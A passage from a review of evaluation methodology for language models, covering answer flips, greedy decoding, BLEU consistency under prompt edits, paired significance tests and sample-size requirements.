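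Some answers flip because the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of answer options and found that flips were most common in these cases, and that more accurate models flipped less. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so a low flip rate is a good sign only when accuracy is also high.

Adeyemi and colleagues and Chokshi both set their models to always choose the most probable next token. This seems to remove randomness, but it also turns a slight preference into a definite answer, which a trivial edit may reverse. Chokshi measured the word overlap between GPT-4o-mini's responses with BLEU, on which identical responses would score 1. Even tidying the spaces and punctuation in the prompt reduced the score to 0.80, so the 0.32 for prompts without stopwords should be compared with 0.80. Miller advises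 keeping the model's usual settings and averaging several responses to each question. In an example with evenly spread difficulty, averaging four responses per question instead of using one halves the variance.

Comparing conditions item by item doesn't correct scoring errors. Adeyemi and colleagues compared theirs this way, and 278 of 320 tests showed a statistically significant change, even after correction for multiple tests. The changes in the scores are real, but the tests don't show whether the model misunderstood the question or the scoring program failed to find its answer.

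Paired results could show whether the one-point losses that Razzhigaev and colleagues report without articles or punctuation are more than noise. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the margin of error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models that answer the same questions. This should also work for several versions of a prompt, such as clean, telegraphic, random and restored.

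The number of questions an experiment needs depends on what share of answers flip. If 23% do, as in the invented example, the experiment needs about 2,200 questions to get an interval of ±2 points. That is about six times the 368 new pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected, so a convincing test of small losses would need a much larger set of new prompts.
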